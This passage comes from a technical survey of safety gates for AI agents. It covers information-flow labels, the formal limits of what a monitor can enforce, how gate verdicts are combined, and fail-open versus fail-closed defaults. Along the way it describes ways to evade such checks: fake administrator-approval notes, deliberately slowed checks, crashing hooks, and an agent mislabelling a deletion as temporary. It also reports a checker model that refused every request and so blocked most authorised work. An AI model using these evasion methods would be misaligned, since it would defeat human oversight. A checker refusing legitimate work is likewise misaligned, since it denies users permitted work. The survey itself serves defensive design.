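Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's creators, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to information-flow control. It scores the protected agent as if nobody could approve a blocked call, and the unprotected agent as if somebody had approved every call. They propose counting the approvals a person has to give. Even a basic system of labels cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

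The agent Prudentia adds three things to FIDES. It gives the planning model the labels and rules, so that the model can avoid plans the gate would block. It requires the model to justify opening a variable. It also lets the user vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. For example, if a trusted colleague's email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

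The researchers measured these savings without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every call that led to a completed task. Vouching for an email also makes a careless approval more harmful, because if the user overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, the agent treats that instruction as trusted from then on.

Prudentia has no matching option to release confidential data from its restrictions. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether someone may receive private information depends heavily on the situation, and a person can judge that better when looking at a specific tool call.

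### Whose norms the labels express

A label is only as good as the judgement behind it, and people disagree about privacy. For PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues had 599 people compare pairs of agent responses in 1,350 scenarios and mark which responses leaked sensitive information. Any two people gave the same answer 78.4% of the time. Part of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's κ corrects for:

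κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For leaks, κ was 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers conventionally call this moderate agreement. Tamber and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement is legitimate, not just carelessness. All the participants were fluent in English, so the results may underweight the expectations of people from other backgrounds.

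One response is to give models more human judgements. When Tamber and colleagues showed AI judges the participants' comments on other responses to the same scenario, the average κ between judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71. They also used the comments to train small models, one of which, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, leaked in 28.6% of scenarios after training, down from 56.1%. But the training combines many people's views into one score, which cannot match what each user wants.

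Thornton and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that an organisation does not need everyone to agree as long as an accountable person or body sets the rule. US health privacy law restricts who may see a patient's record, but it does not specify which nurse in a clinic may see which record, so someone at the clinic has to decide.

Privacy Conductor checks whether access is allowed before an agent receives a document. Each document has a sensitivity level and a list of permitted roles. For a document about a person, the requester must also be assigned to that person, so a doctor cannot open the charts of other doctors' patients. The gate ignores the wording of the request. In a test on 2,520 combinations of requester and document from a fictional clinic, it followed the written policy every time, which is the expected result for this kind of software.

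Privacy Conductor controls what an agent may read on someone's behalf, but not what the agent then sends. It would give the medical report to an agent working for Ms Ortega's claims handler, because the handler may read it. Stopping the agent from emailing the report to Ms Ortega would still require a check before the email is sent.

### The cost of labels

Zhong and colleagues accept that labelling will probably burden developers and call this an open problem. One obvious way to reduce the burden is to have a model write the labels, which Thornton and colleagues tested with six models, one of them in two configurations, on the clinic's 105 documents. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Across the same 2,520 combinations of requester and document, the gate using the models' labels allowed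 between 9 and 64 that the clinic's policy denied, and refused between 26 and 100 that the policy permitted.

One person wrote the reference labels, so some of these differences might be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When each labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed between attempts. Taking a majority vote did not solve the problem, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it produced 66 improper releases, more than any single attempt.

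The models lacked the information they needed. A document's text shows that it is a medical record, but not whom the clinic has decided to trust with it. Checkers for coding agents failed for the same reason when nobody had told them whose files the agent could delete. Models still made mistakes when a written law set the rules. On 214 cases based on US court decisions about health privacy, the most accurate model was right 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

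Some labels can be assigned without a model and with little work. Costa and colleagues derive an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the sender may have shared the contents more widely. Zhong and colleagues suggest labelling an email by field, with the subject and body untrusted because anyone can write in them, and the sender's address possibly trusted because it has to follow a strict format. Costa and colleagues add that mail servers can verify the address. Lahjouji and Colaco note that some data warehouses already tie each access to a declared purpose, and argue that an agent's queries should follow the same rules. Detectors of sensitive data can propose labels for the remaining data.

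Thornton and colleagues recommend that a model draft the descriptive parts of each label, an accountable person check the list of who may receive the document, and the gate enforce the result. They have not yet tested this arrangement, so nobody has measured how much of a reviewer's time it would take.

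## Which rules a check before execution can enforce

Most of the gate errors described so far come from missing rules, missing facts or poor judgement. But there are some rules that a gate cannot enforce if it can only allow or block actions, even if it knows everything the agent has done. Computer scientists worked out why for ordinary programs around 2000, and researchers have since adapted the theory to agents.

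### Runs and safety properties

A run is the sequence of actions that an agent carries out. If an agent looks up an order, refunds $60 and emails the customer, its run is:

look up → refund → email

A prefix is any opening part of a run, such as "look up → refund". A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix such that all runs beginning with that prefix also violate the rule, so nothing later can repair the violation.

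The shop's limit of $200 in refunds per customer per day is a safety property because once the total reaches, say, $240, the agent has broken the rule, whatever it does next. The term has nothing to do with harm, so "never send email on a Tuesday" is also a safety property.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

A monitor that watches a program and can only terminate it can enforce nothing but safety properties, as Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The argument has three steps:

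1. The monitor observes a single run, so it can enforce only a rule that judges each run on its own.
2. It can't see the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, because the program might end before it repairs the violation. An enforceable rule therefore can't let later actions turn a bad prefix into a good run.
3. A monitor that rejects a run does so after a finite number of actions, so every violation must show by then.

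Those three conditions together define a safety property.

The monitor can base its decisions on what the program did earlier. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates the program. *VIGIL* (2026) applies the same theory to agents' tool calls, with rules that cover the order and history of a whole run. It turns each decision into one query to a solver, which is possible because the recorded run is always finite.

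However, some safety properties cannot be enforced. For example, a monitor cannot guarantee that no user waits more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states more generally that a safeguard for an AI system can suppress only events that the system controls, and can base its decisions only on what it observes.

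### Suppressing and inserting actions

A gate usually blocks one action and lets the agent carry on instead of terminating it. Schneider noted that letting the monitor notify the program of a violation, instead of ending it, would not add any enforceable rules. Letting the monitor drop or add actions does change which rules it can enforce. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) described four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only end the run. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can end the run or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all of these.

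A monitor should be sound, meaning that the actions it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of any run that already obeyed the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce any rule that an idle agent obeys by blocking every action.

Suppose the shop allows a refund only after the agent has recorded it in a log, and the agent proposes the steps in the wrong order:

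look up → refund → log → email

| Monitor's response | What actually runs |
|---|---|
| Stop the run | look up |
| Suppress the refund | look up → log → email |
| Insert a log entry | look up → log → refund → log → email |
| Hold the refund and release it later | look up → log → refund → email |

All four results obey the rule, but suppression leaves a log entry and an email about a refund that never happened. The last response requires an edit automaton, which lets the agent continue as if the refund had gone through, then inserts the refund once the log entry arrives.

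Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that holding actions back can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose the log entry may come at any time after the refund. The prefix "look up → refund" breaks the rule, but a later log entry fixes the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can still enforce it by releasing each refund together with its log entry. Ligatti and colleagues call such rules renewal properties, for which an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid.

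The method works only if the monitor can simulate an action without carrying it out. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. The monitor has to send the message and can't take it back. Agents are often in this position, because the model usually needs the result of one tool call to choose the next.

### The customer must be told

An insurer's manual might require the company to notify every customer whose claim it refuses. This is a liveness property: any finite run can still be extended into one that complies. If the agent has not yet written to a customer, it could still do so next. No finite run is enough to establish a violation, so a check before execution never has an action to block.

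Schneider made the same point about online sales. After a customer pays, a monitor can block the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver if the seller just stops.

A deadline makes the rule a safety property, because a missed deadline is visible. But a gate still can't enforce it, because a gate acts only when the agent proposes something. The insurer could instead forbid the agent from closing the claim before sending the letter. A gate can enforce that rule, but the agent can comply by doing nothing. To be sure that Ms Ortega hears about the refusal, the insurer needs a person or another program to send the letter when the deadline arrives.

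### Rules that compare several runs

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free or busy, but not why. In this version of their example, two runs differ only in the reason for a busy slot:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | Tuesday, Thursday | Tuesday, Thursday |
| Reason Monday is busy | Team meeting | Confidential interview |
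| Slot the assistant offers | Tuesday | Thursday |

Both offers are accurate and permitted. But if the assistant tends to offer Thursday when there is an interview, a colleague who notices the pattern can learn something private. The rule that forbids this is:

If two runs have the same purpose and the same free and busy times, they must disclose the same thing.

No single run can break this rule, because the rule compares runs with each other. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never blocks a compliant run therefore can't block any run. Pandey and colleagues prove that this holds whatever model or method the monitor uses. Schneider's first step excludes rules about information flow because a single run can't break them.

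A gate can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, it could block every message once the assistant has read the reasons, much as a system of information-flow labels would, but this would also block many harmless messages.

Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models a pair of such runs. The models approved almost every action when they judged each one alone, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrails in the paper's survey compares runs. A guardrail that compared them could still gather only statistical evidence, because a model's choices also vary by chance.

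Other violations can be detected only by considering several actions from the same run together. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent combined permitted steps in a way that exceeded the user's consent. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that tracked how the actions combined prevented all of these violations. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation, but this was due to the model's behaviour rather than a monitor.

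### Where agents strain the theory

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts these results to agents, using an assistant that can send email and transfer money. It has three rules:

- Never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user revokes access.

Ray identifies four assumptions in the older theory that hold less well for such an assistant. The theory assumes a monitor can tell whether a condition is true, but "contains personal data" requires a judgement that may be wrong. Edit automata need to delay actions, and a transfer can't be undone. Tool calls carry unbounded data, such as any recipient or amount, so a gate can't list every possible action in advance. Finally, untrusted content can steer what the agent proposes.

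Ray offers two kinds of guarantee, but no theorem in the paper removes all four assumptions at once. The exact guarantee covers every possible sequence of proposals if the gate has correct information about whether the conditions in its rules are met. The statistical guarantee keeps the average risk of an unsafe session below a chosen limit if future violations resemble the ones used to set up the gate.

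### The exact guarantee

Ray's main theorem is that a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate has enough memory to recognise which prefixes are still good. The gate's memory consists of a finite set of states, a limited number of stored values, and counters, including one for each recipient if necessary.

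The transfer limit needs one counter per recipient and day, like the running total behind the shop's daily refund limit. The rule about revoked access needs only a flag that records whether the user has revoked it. No gate can ensure that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because the confirmation may never come if the gate allows the payment, and blocking the payment may stop a run that would have complied. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

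An enforceable rule can still be hard to analyse. If policy conditions can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can determine for every policy whether it could ever block anything. Ray shows that a program can always determine this for a more limited language, in which counters only go up and each condition compares one counter with a fixed number. This language can express spending limits, rate limits and revocation.

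Proofs are also possible for larger policies. *Tether* uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that a 24-rule policy preserves seven safety properties in every finite run of permitted actions.

### The statistical guarantee

For rules that depend on a fallible judge, Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For any given information and miss rate, there is a minimum false-block rate that no threshold, prompt or vote among several models can beat. New information can lower that minimum, which is consistent with the November finding that writing down the user's scope reduced both misses and false blocks.

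To get a guarantee, the operator collects n known violations and has the judge give each a risk score. Let δ be the acceptable risk of an unsafe session, and H the number of actions in a session. Then:

k = (n + 1) × δ ÷ H, rounded down

The gate blocks every action whose score is at or above the kth-lowest score among the known violations. If k is zero, it blocks every action, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the agent useless.

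For a 5% risk target, the operator needs at least 19 known violations to calibrate a check on a single action. For a session of 20 actions, the operator needs at least 399, because the risk target is divided by the number of actions. Anthropic had found only 52 real overeager actions, which would support a target no lower than about 38% for 20-action sessions. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids this division, but the operator then needs a sample of sessions that resembles future ones.

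An attacker can also change what the judge reads. If this raises the miss rate by at most η per action, the limit on the risk over H actions rises from δ to δ + Hη. If η is 20 percentage points, the limit exceeds 100% within five actions, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### Ray's experiments

Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, including 35 attackers' goals. The judges ranked an attack as riskier than an ordinary request between 66% and 86% of the time. With a 5% target, every judge had too few known violations and blocked everything. With a 10% target, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary requests.

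These judges read instructions without a conversation, which made the task harder. A separate test used 123 pairs with identical actions and text. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 0.5 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in every pair.

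Ray then added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Results for the other three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were inconclusive. The note would not affect the transfer limit, because that check does not take it as input.

In the last experiment, Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo sessions under attack, with no gate and with each of two gates:

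| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In one group of 560 sessions, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge used a more lenient threshold, and its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

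Blocking also changed what the agent did next. Ray reran 389 sessions with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Recordings of an agent without a gate therefore can't show how well the gate will work. The models were far weaker than current ones, so the experiments are better evidence that blocking changes an agent's later actions than of how many attacks a modern gate would stop.

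### Separating exact conditions from judgements

Ray advises writing a condition as code wherever software can evaluate it from reliable data, and using a calibrated judge only for the rest. For example, code can check the amount of a refund or the presence of a supervisor's signature, but deciding whether a letter contains personal data or amounts to a refusal requires judgement.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python tests to check a tool call's arguments and the state of a database. These exact checks can also raise task success by stopping an agent from silently corrupting a record that the rest of the task depends on.

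Even an exact check can miss violations if its definitions are incomplete. Schneider warned that a ban on sending messages works only if "send" covers every way of sending one. Similarly, an agent could get around a refund limit by issuing store credit through another tool that the limit doesn't cover.

Many rules combine both kinds of condition. In Ray's email rule, software can check the approved list exactly, so only messages to other recipients need a judge. An organisation can also replace the judgement with a stricter exact rule. Under Schneider's theory, a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original, though it may block actions that the original permits. For instance, the insurer could let its agent attach only files that the insurer's letter-writing software has produced and fingerprinted. That rule would prevent the agent from attaching the other driver's medical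 report, but not from copying a sentence from it into the body of the email.

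## Why one failed check stops the action

A guardrail stack needs a rule for combining the verdicts of its gates. The strictest common rule lets an action run only if every gate passes it. A gate can fail an action by rejecting it, for instance because no supervisor has approved a refusal, or by giving no verdict because it crashed, timed out or sent a reply that the harness could not read. Each case needs its own argument for blocking, because a rejection is evidence about the action, while a missing verdict is mostly evidence about the gate.

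### Why gates should not vote

The email to Ms Ortega has to meet three conditions: the handler wants it sent, the manual allows it, and she may receive everything in it. Each gate tests one condition, and each of the faults discussed so far breaks only one:

| Fault in the email | Semantic gate | Policy gate | Data gate | Majority vote | All must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handler asked only for a draft | Fail | Pass | Pass | Send | Block |
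| No supervisor has signed | Pass | Fail | Pass | Send | Block |
| The medical report is attached | Pass | Pass | Fail | Send | Block |

Under a majority vote, the agent would send all three emails. Voting helps when several fairly reliable judges answer the same question and make different mistakes, but these gates each check something different. The semantic gate has no access to the insurer's signature records, so its pass is no evidence that a signature exists.

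Averaging has the same flaw. Suppose each gate estimates the probability that its condition holds. For the email with the medical report, the semantic gate gives 97%, the policy gate 100% and the data gate 4%. The average is 67%, which would clear a threshold of 50%. But the email is proper only if all three conditions hold, and the chance of that can't exceed 4%. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances that the email violates each condition, then:

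Chance of at least one violation ≥ the largest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

No score from another gate can bring the total below that.

Google's policy engine follows the all-must-pass rule. Google Cloud says it denies any call that fails either of two checks, one against the user's request and one against the company's rules. Codex's reviewer instead weighs the user's authorisation against the risk, so low risk can make up for weak authorisation. That is how, in the November study by Yang and colleagues, it approved some actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised.

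An older argument for the rule is Saltzer and Schroeder's design principle that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because no single accident or deception is enough to open it. Multiple gates protect an agent less than this suggests, because an attacker who wants a medical report only has to get past the gates that would block sending it, which may be the data gate alone.

A gate can still use voting internally. Three detectors that search for card numbers all check the same condition, as do the two stages of auto mode's classifier. A company can combine their results however it likes, as long as the gate returns a single verdict on its condition. An approval can also change a gate's verdict from no to yes without outvoting other checks. The supervisor's signature makes the policy gate's condition true, which the handler's insistence could not do.

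### The cost of running a doubtful action

A no from a fallible gate may be wrong, so blocking is a decision under uncertainty. Let p be the chance that the action violates a condition, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit of running it if it does not. Running the action is worthwhile only if:

p × H < (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p < B ÷ (B + H).

Some actions do much more harm than others. Anthropic graded harmful actions in real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

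Suppose two actions would each save a developer $5 of time. If the first is wrong, undoing it costs $10. If the second is wrong, it destroys records worth $20,000. Suppose also that one in 1,000 proposed actions is a violation and the gate has auto mode's error rates from March, so it misses 17% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions. If the gate blocks an action, the chance that it is a violation rises from 0.1% to about 17%. If the gate passes it, the chance falls to about 0.017%.

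| Gate's answer | Chance of violation | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.017% | Less than $0.01 against $5.00: run | $3.40 against $5.00: run |
| No verdict | 0.1% | $0.01 against $5.00: run | $20 against $5.00: block |
| No | 17% | $1.70 against $4.15: run | $3,400 against $4.15: block |

Each cell lists the expected harm, then the expected benefit. The strict rule holds fully for the irreversible action, which is worth running only after a pass. For the reversible action, the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm even after a failed check, because five in six blocks are mistakes and an action that was wrongly run is easy to undo.

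This is a real objection to blocking on every no, though it is weaker than the table suggests. An exact check on a signature or a dollar limit is almost never wrong, so p is close to 100% after a no, and no ordinary benefit is large enough to justify acting. A block also rarely destroys the whole benefit. If a user can still approve the action, and the delay costs $1, a wrong block loses $1 instead of $5. The expected loss is then $1.70 from acting and $0.83 from blocking, so blocking is better. The agent also has no authority to weigh some rules against the benefit of acting. For example, the insurer's manual requires a signature whatever the letter is worth.

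The inequality is most useful inside a gate, where it can set the level of suspicion at which a model's check fails. That threshold can be lower for production databases than for scratch files. The all-must-pass rule can then combine the gates' results without weighing them again, so passing one condition doesn't excuse failing another.

### How false blocks add up

Every gate in the stack adds its own false blocks, and an agent passes through the stack many times in a session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 minus the product of all the pass rates. For n checks that each have a false-block rate of f:

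Chance of at least one false block = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Permitted calls in the session | One gate at 0.4% | Three gates at 0.4% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 18% | 45% |
| 200 | 55% | 91% |

A rate that looks negligible for one call therefore interrupts most long sessions.

Real errors are not independent. If a classifier wrongly blocks a project's usual deployment command, it will probably do so each time the agent tries it, so false blocks cluster in a few frustrating sessions. If errors were independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% per call would reach Gusto's figure, a block in about 10% of sessions, after only 26 checked calls per session. Either few calls per session reach Gusto's classifier or the blocks come in clusters.

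Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested an especially strict design, in which one blocked call ends the whole run. They gave agents reusable written procedures, called skills, and had a fixed checker review each proposed call. With the model Qwen3-30B, the checker cut the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points across three benchmarks. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell by 2.7, 7.1 and 7.7 points, an average of 5.8.

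The loss of accuracy depended on the tasks as well as the checker. For agents without skills, accuracy fell by 10.4 points on one benchmark and not at all on the other two. Stopping at the first block also did not prevent harmful actions that the checker passed. With the checker on, between 6.9% and 44% of harmful requests still led to an unsafe action.

### Errors that gates share

Extra gates reduce misses only if they catch different things. Under the all-must-pass rule, a harmful action runs only if every gate misses it. For two gates:

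Joint miss rate = m₁ × c

Here m₁ is the first gate's miss rate, and c is the share of those misses that the second gate also lets through. Suppose each gate misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, c is 10% and the pair misses 1%. If c is instead 80%, the pair misses 8%, and the second gate adds little except false blocks.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 human testers shows this overlap between a person's misses and a model's. Each tester received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts in a coding session. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Of the 116 that auto mode allowed, the testers blocked only 6, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have lowered the miss rate from auto mode's 11.0% to 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have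 fallen to 9.5%.

Models that read the same evidence share blind spots because they lack the same information. Nearly all the out-of-scope actions in the November study broke a rule that no checker had received, and a second model with the same input would also have had to guess it. A policy gate that looks up the signature therefore adds more protection than another model that reads the same email. The best argument for running all three kinds of gate is that each can look up different information.

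### Cheap gates first

When every gate has to pass an action, the order of the gates doesn't affect the verdict. It does affect the cost, because the stack can stop at the first no. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the delays of three gates in order, and q₁ and q₂ are the shares of actions that the first two pass, then:

Average delay = t₁ + q₁ × t₂ + q₁ × q₂ × t₃

Suppose a policy rule takes 2 milliseconds, a data scan 10 and a model's judgement 2,000, and each gate blocks 1% of the actions it receives. The checks take an average of 1,972 milliseconds per action with the fastest gate first, and 2,012 with the slowest first. The difference is only 2% because nearly every action passes the quick gates and still has to wait for the model. The checks become much faster only if harmless actions skip the model. Several slow gates can also run at the same time, so the agent waits only for the slowest.

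Claude Code also puts fixed rules first and the model last, but there the order does change the outcome, because a command that a rule allows normally skips the classifier. Anthropic makes exceptions where a rule approves only part of what an action does. When a sandboxed shell command comes with a list of network hosts it needs, the call goes to the classifier even if a rule allows the command, because the rule doesn't cover the hosts. Writes to certain protected files also go to the classifier even if a rule allows them.

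### When a gate gives no verdict

If a gate returns no usable verdict, the stack can fail closed, which blocks the action, or fail open, which allows it. The classic argument for failing closed comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless some condition permits it. Designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and it is safer if access to those is denied by default.

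They also argued that mistakes are easier to notice in one design than in the other. A mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing people who should have access, and they complain. One that excludes people tends to fail by letting someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The principle concerns design mistakes, but the same reasoning applies to an outage. People will soon notice if an agent suddenly can't send email, but an agent that sends email unchecked looks as if it is working well.

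Products differ in what they do:

| Product | Failure | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | The classifier is unavailable, times out or sends an unreadable reply | Block |
| Claude Code, auto mode | The conversation is too long for the classifier, and Claude Code can't shorten it | Ask the user, or block if nobody is present |
| Claude Code, auto mode | The classifier is unavailable to review a subagent's finished work | Deliver the report with a note to verify the work |
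| Claude Code, custom check | The check crashes with an ordinary error | Allow |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, external check | No decision within one second | Allow |
| Faramesh | The check times out, or an operator uses the kill switch | Deny or defer |

Claude Code distinguishes a missing verdict from a denial. If a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation, Claude Code blocks the action. According to Anthropic, it also tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that retrying won't help. If other software alters a call after the review, Claude Code can treat the verdict as missing, since the review did not cover the altered call. OpenAI also reports a timeout in Codex's reviewer separately from a denial, noting that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

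Falling back on asking a tired user may be closer to failing open than to failing closed. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts approved about 95% of the dangerous commands.

In Claude Code, a company can write custom checks, called hooks, that run before a tool call. A hook blocks the call by exiting with error code 2. With any other error code, execution continues, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation. If an insurer wrote a hook to scan attachments for medical records, a damaged PDF that crashed the scanner would get through. An unofficial guide, claude.nagdy.me, reports that recent versions have a setting that makes a failed hook block the action, but it is off by default. A hook that runs normally and returns nothing is safer because it doesn't approve the call, which still goes through the ordinary permission checks, according to Anthropic's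 *Hooks reference*.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside security service. Microsoft writes that the agent "assumes approval" if no answer arrives within one second. According to its preview documentation, an administrator can choose to block the call instead. Shivakumar and colleagues estimate that a typical model call takes 1 to 10 seconds, so a security service that relied on one would often miss the deadline, and the default setting would then let the tool call through unchecked.

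Timeouts are more likely with long conversations and large attachments, which take longer to check, and an attacker may be able to supply both. If a gate fails open, allowing the action when a check times out, the attacker has a reason to make the check slow.

Exact rules can also be impossible to apply when data is missing. Applying the shop's daily refund limit requires the total already refunded that day, and if the database that holds it is down, nobody can tell whether another $60 is within the limit. Anthropic's gateway for company accounts blocks a request as a precaution when it can't read the records of past spending it needs to apply its spending caps.

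### A checker that refused every request

The November study accidentally tested failing closed. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code's checker, the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code counts a refusal as a block, so every action the fast stage flagged stayed blocked.

| | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5.5, refusals block | Opus 5.5, if refusals had allowed |
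|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions that got through | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Authorised actions blocked | 23 of 224 | 134 of 224 | 0 of 224 |

The last column follows from the product's logic: if refusals had counted as approvals, the second stage could not have blocked anything.

With the stronger model, misses fell from 42% to 4%, but false blocks on authorised actions rose from 10% to 60%. The lower miss rate is misleading on its own, because the model had judged nothing at the second stage. The wording may have been at fault. In a separate procedure, the researchers added a version with one renamed field in the second stage, apparently to get round the model's refusals.

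The case supports Saltzer and Schroeder's point about visibility. A developer would soon notice a tool that blocked 60% of permitted work. If refusals had been counted as approvals, the checker would have let everything through without interruption. The case also gives operators a reason to count missing verdicts separately from real denials.

### The case against always failing closed

The first drawback is lower availability. If every gate has to respond, an outage at any one of them stops the agent. Three gates that each work 99.9% of the time, with independent outages, are all working only 99.7% of the time. At least one is therefore down for about 26 hours a year, compared with 9 hours for a single gate. Even a trivial fault can stop the agent. In earlier versions of Claude Code, an expired login token made auto mode deny every action it was supposed to check until something refreshed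 the token. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code refresh the token and try again. Failing closed also lets an attacker halt the agents by overloading the gate they all depend on.

A deeper objection is that doing nothing may be dangerous. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder assumed a computer's job is to provide information. If that computer refuses a request, the user keeps the access they already had, and nothing gets worse. The assumption fails when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut building heaters off from their server. The heaters kept rebooting to restore the connection, and the heating shut down. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand. Massacci also cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which pilots could not override software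 that was acting on faulty sensor readings.

Agents face similar problems. If an agent finds a leaked password and proposes to revoke it, blocking the call leaves the password usable by whoever has it. The cost inequality can handle such cases if B includes the harm the action would prevent. If the leak could cost $50,000 and a mistaken revocation would cost $2,000 in downtime, the action is worth running unless the chance of a violation exceeds 96%.

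Finally, people switch off checks that interrupt them. Anthropic reported in August that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These figures reflect annoyance with all approval prompts, not only mistaken blocks, but they show how readily users bypass controls. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this too, and made ease of use one of their eight principles.

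If s is the share of sessions with the gate off, and harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, then:

Overall miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m

With 25% of sessions unprotected and a gate that misses 17%, the overall miss rate is 38%. If a stricter gate missed only 5% but annoyed so many people that 40% of sessions ran without it, the overall miss rate would rise to 43%.

### Setting strictness by reversibility

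These objections are strongest against a rule that treats every action alike. The sums for the two $5 actions suggest an alternative, which is to let the response to a missing verdict depend on how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could undo it. A company might set its defaults like this:

| Action | If a gate returns a no | If a gate gives no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft that the system keeps in earlier versions | Block | Allow, and record that the check was missing |
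| Restart a test service | Block | Retry the check, then ask a person |
| Send an email, pay a refund, delete production records | Block | Block until the gate answers |
| Revoke a leaked password | Ask a person at once | Follow an emergency rule written in advance |

Claude Code already works partly this way. When the classifier is down, an agent can continue with most file reads and project edits, but shell commands have to wait. Anthropic recommends read-only work in the meantime.

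Trusted software or a person has to do the sorting, because an agent may describe a deletion as temporary so that it can proceed. The emergency rule should name the exact action and the evidence required, such as an alert from the company's own scanner. Otherwise, a planted message claiming an emergency could trigger the rule.

Disclosing private data also can't be undone. A developer can restore a file, and a shop can sometimes recover a refund, but Ms Ortega will still know what was in the other driver's medical report after she has read it. A data gate on outgoing messages should therefore fail closed even when the message looks trivial.

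## What happens after an action is blocked

Blocking an action leaves the user's task unfinished. The harness can then halt the run, tell the agent why the action was blocked and let it try again, or ask a person. The right choice depends on whether the agent can fix the problem itself and whether it is still safe to let it try.

If the data gate blocks the email to Ms Ortega because the medical report is attached, the agent can remove the report and propose the email again. If the email is blocked because the supervisor hasn't signed off the refusal, the agent can't sign it off itself, so the harness has to ask the supervisor. If the agent instead tries to send a hundred claim files to a stranger, it is probably following an instruction planted in its context. A second attempt would start from the same context, so the harness should halt the run.

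Anthropic halts the run when a model tries to break out of a test environment. Stopping a test early does little damage, but halting ordinary work does more, because most blocks are mistakes when harmful calls are rare. Ending each run at the first block lowered accuracy on harmless tasks in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

### Limits on repeated denials

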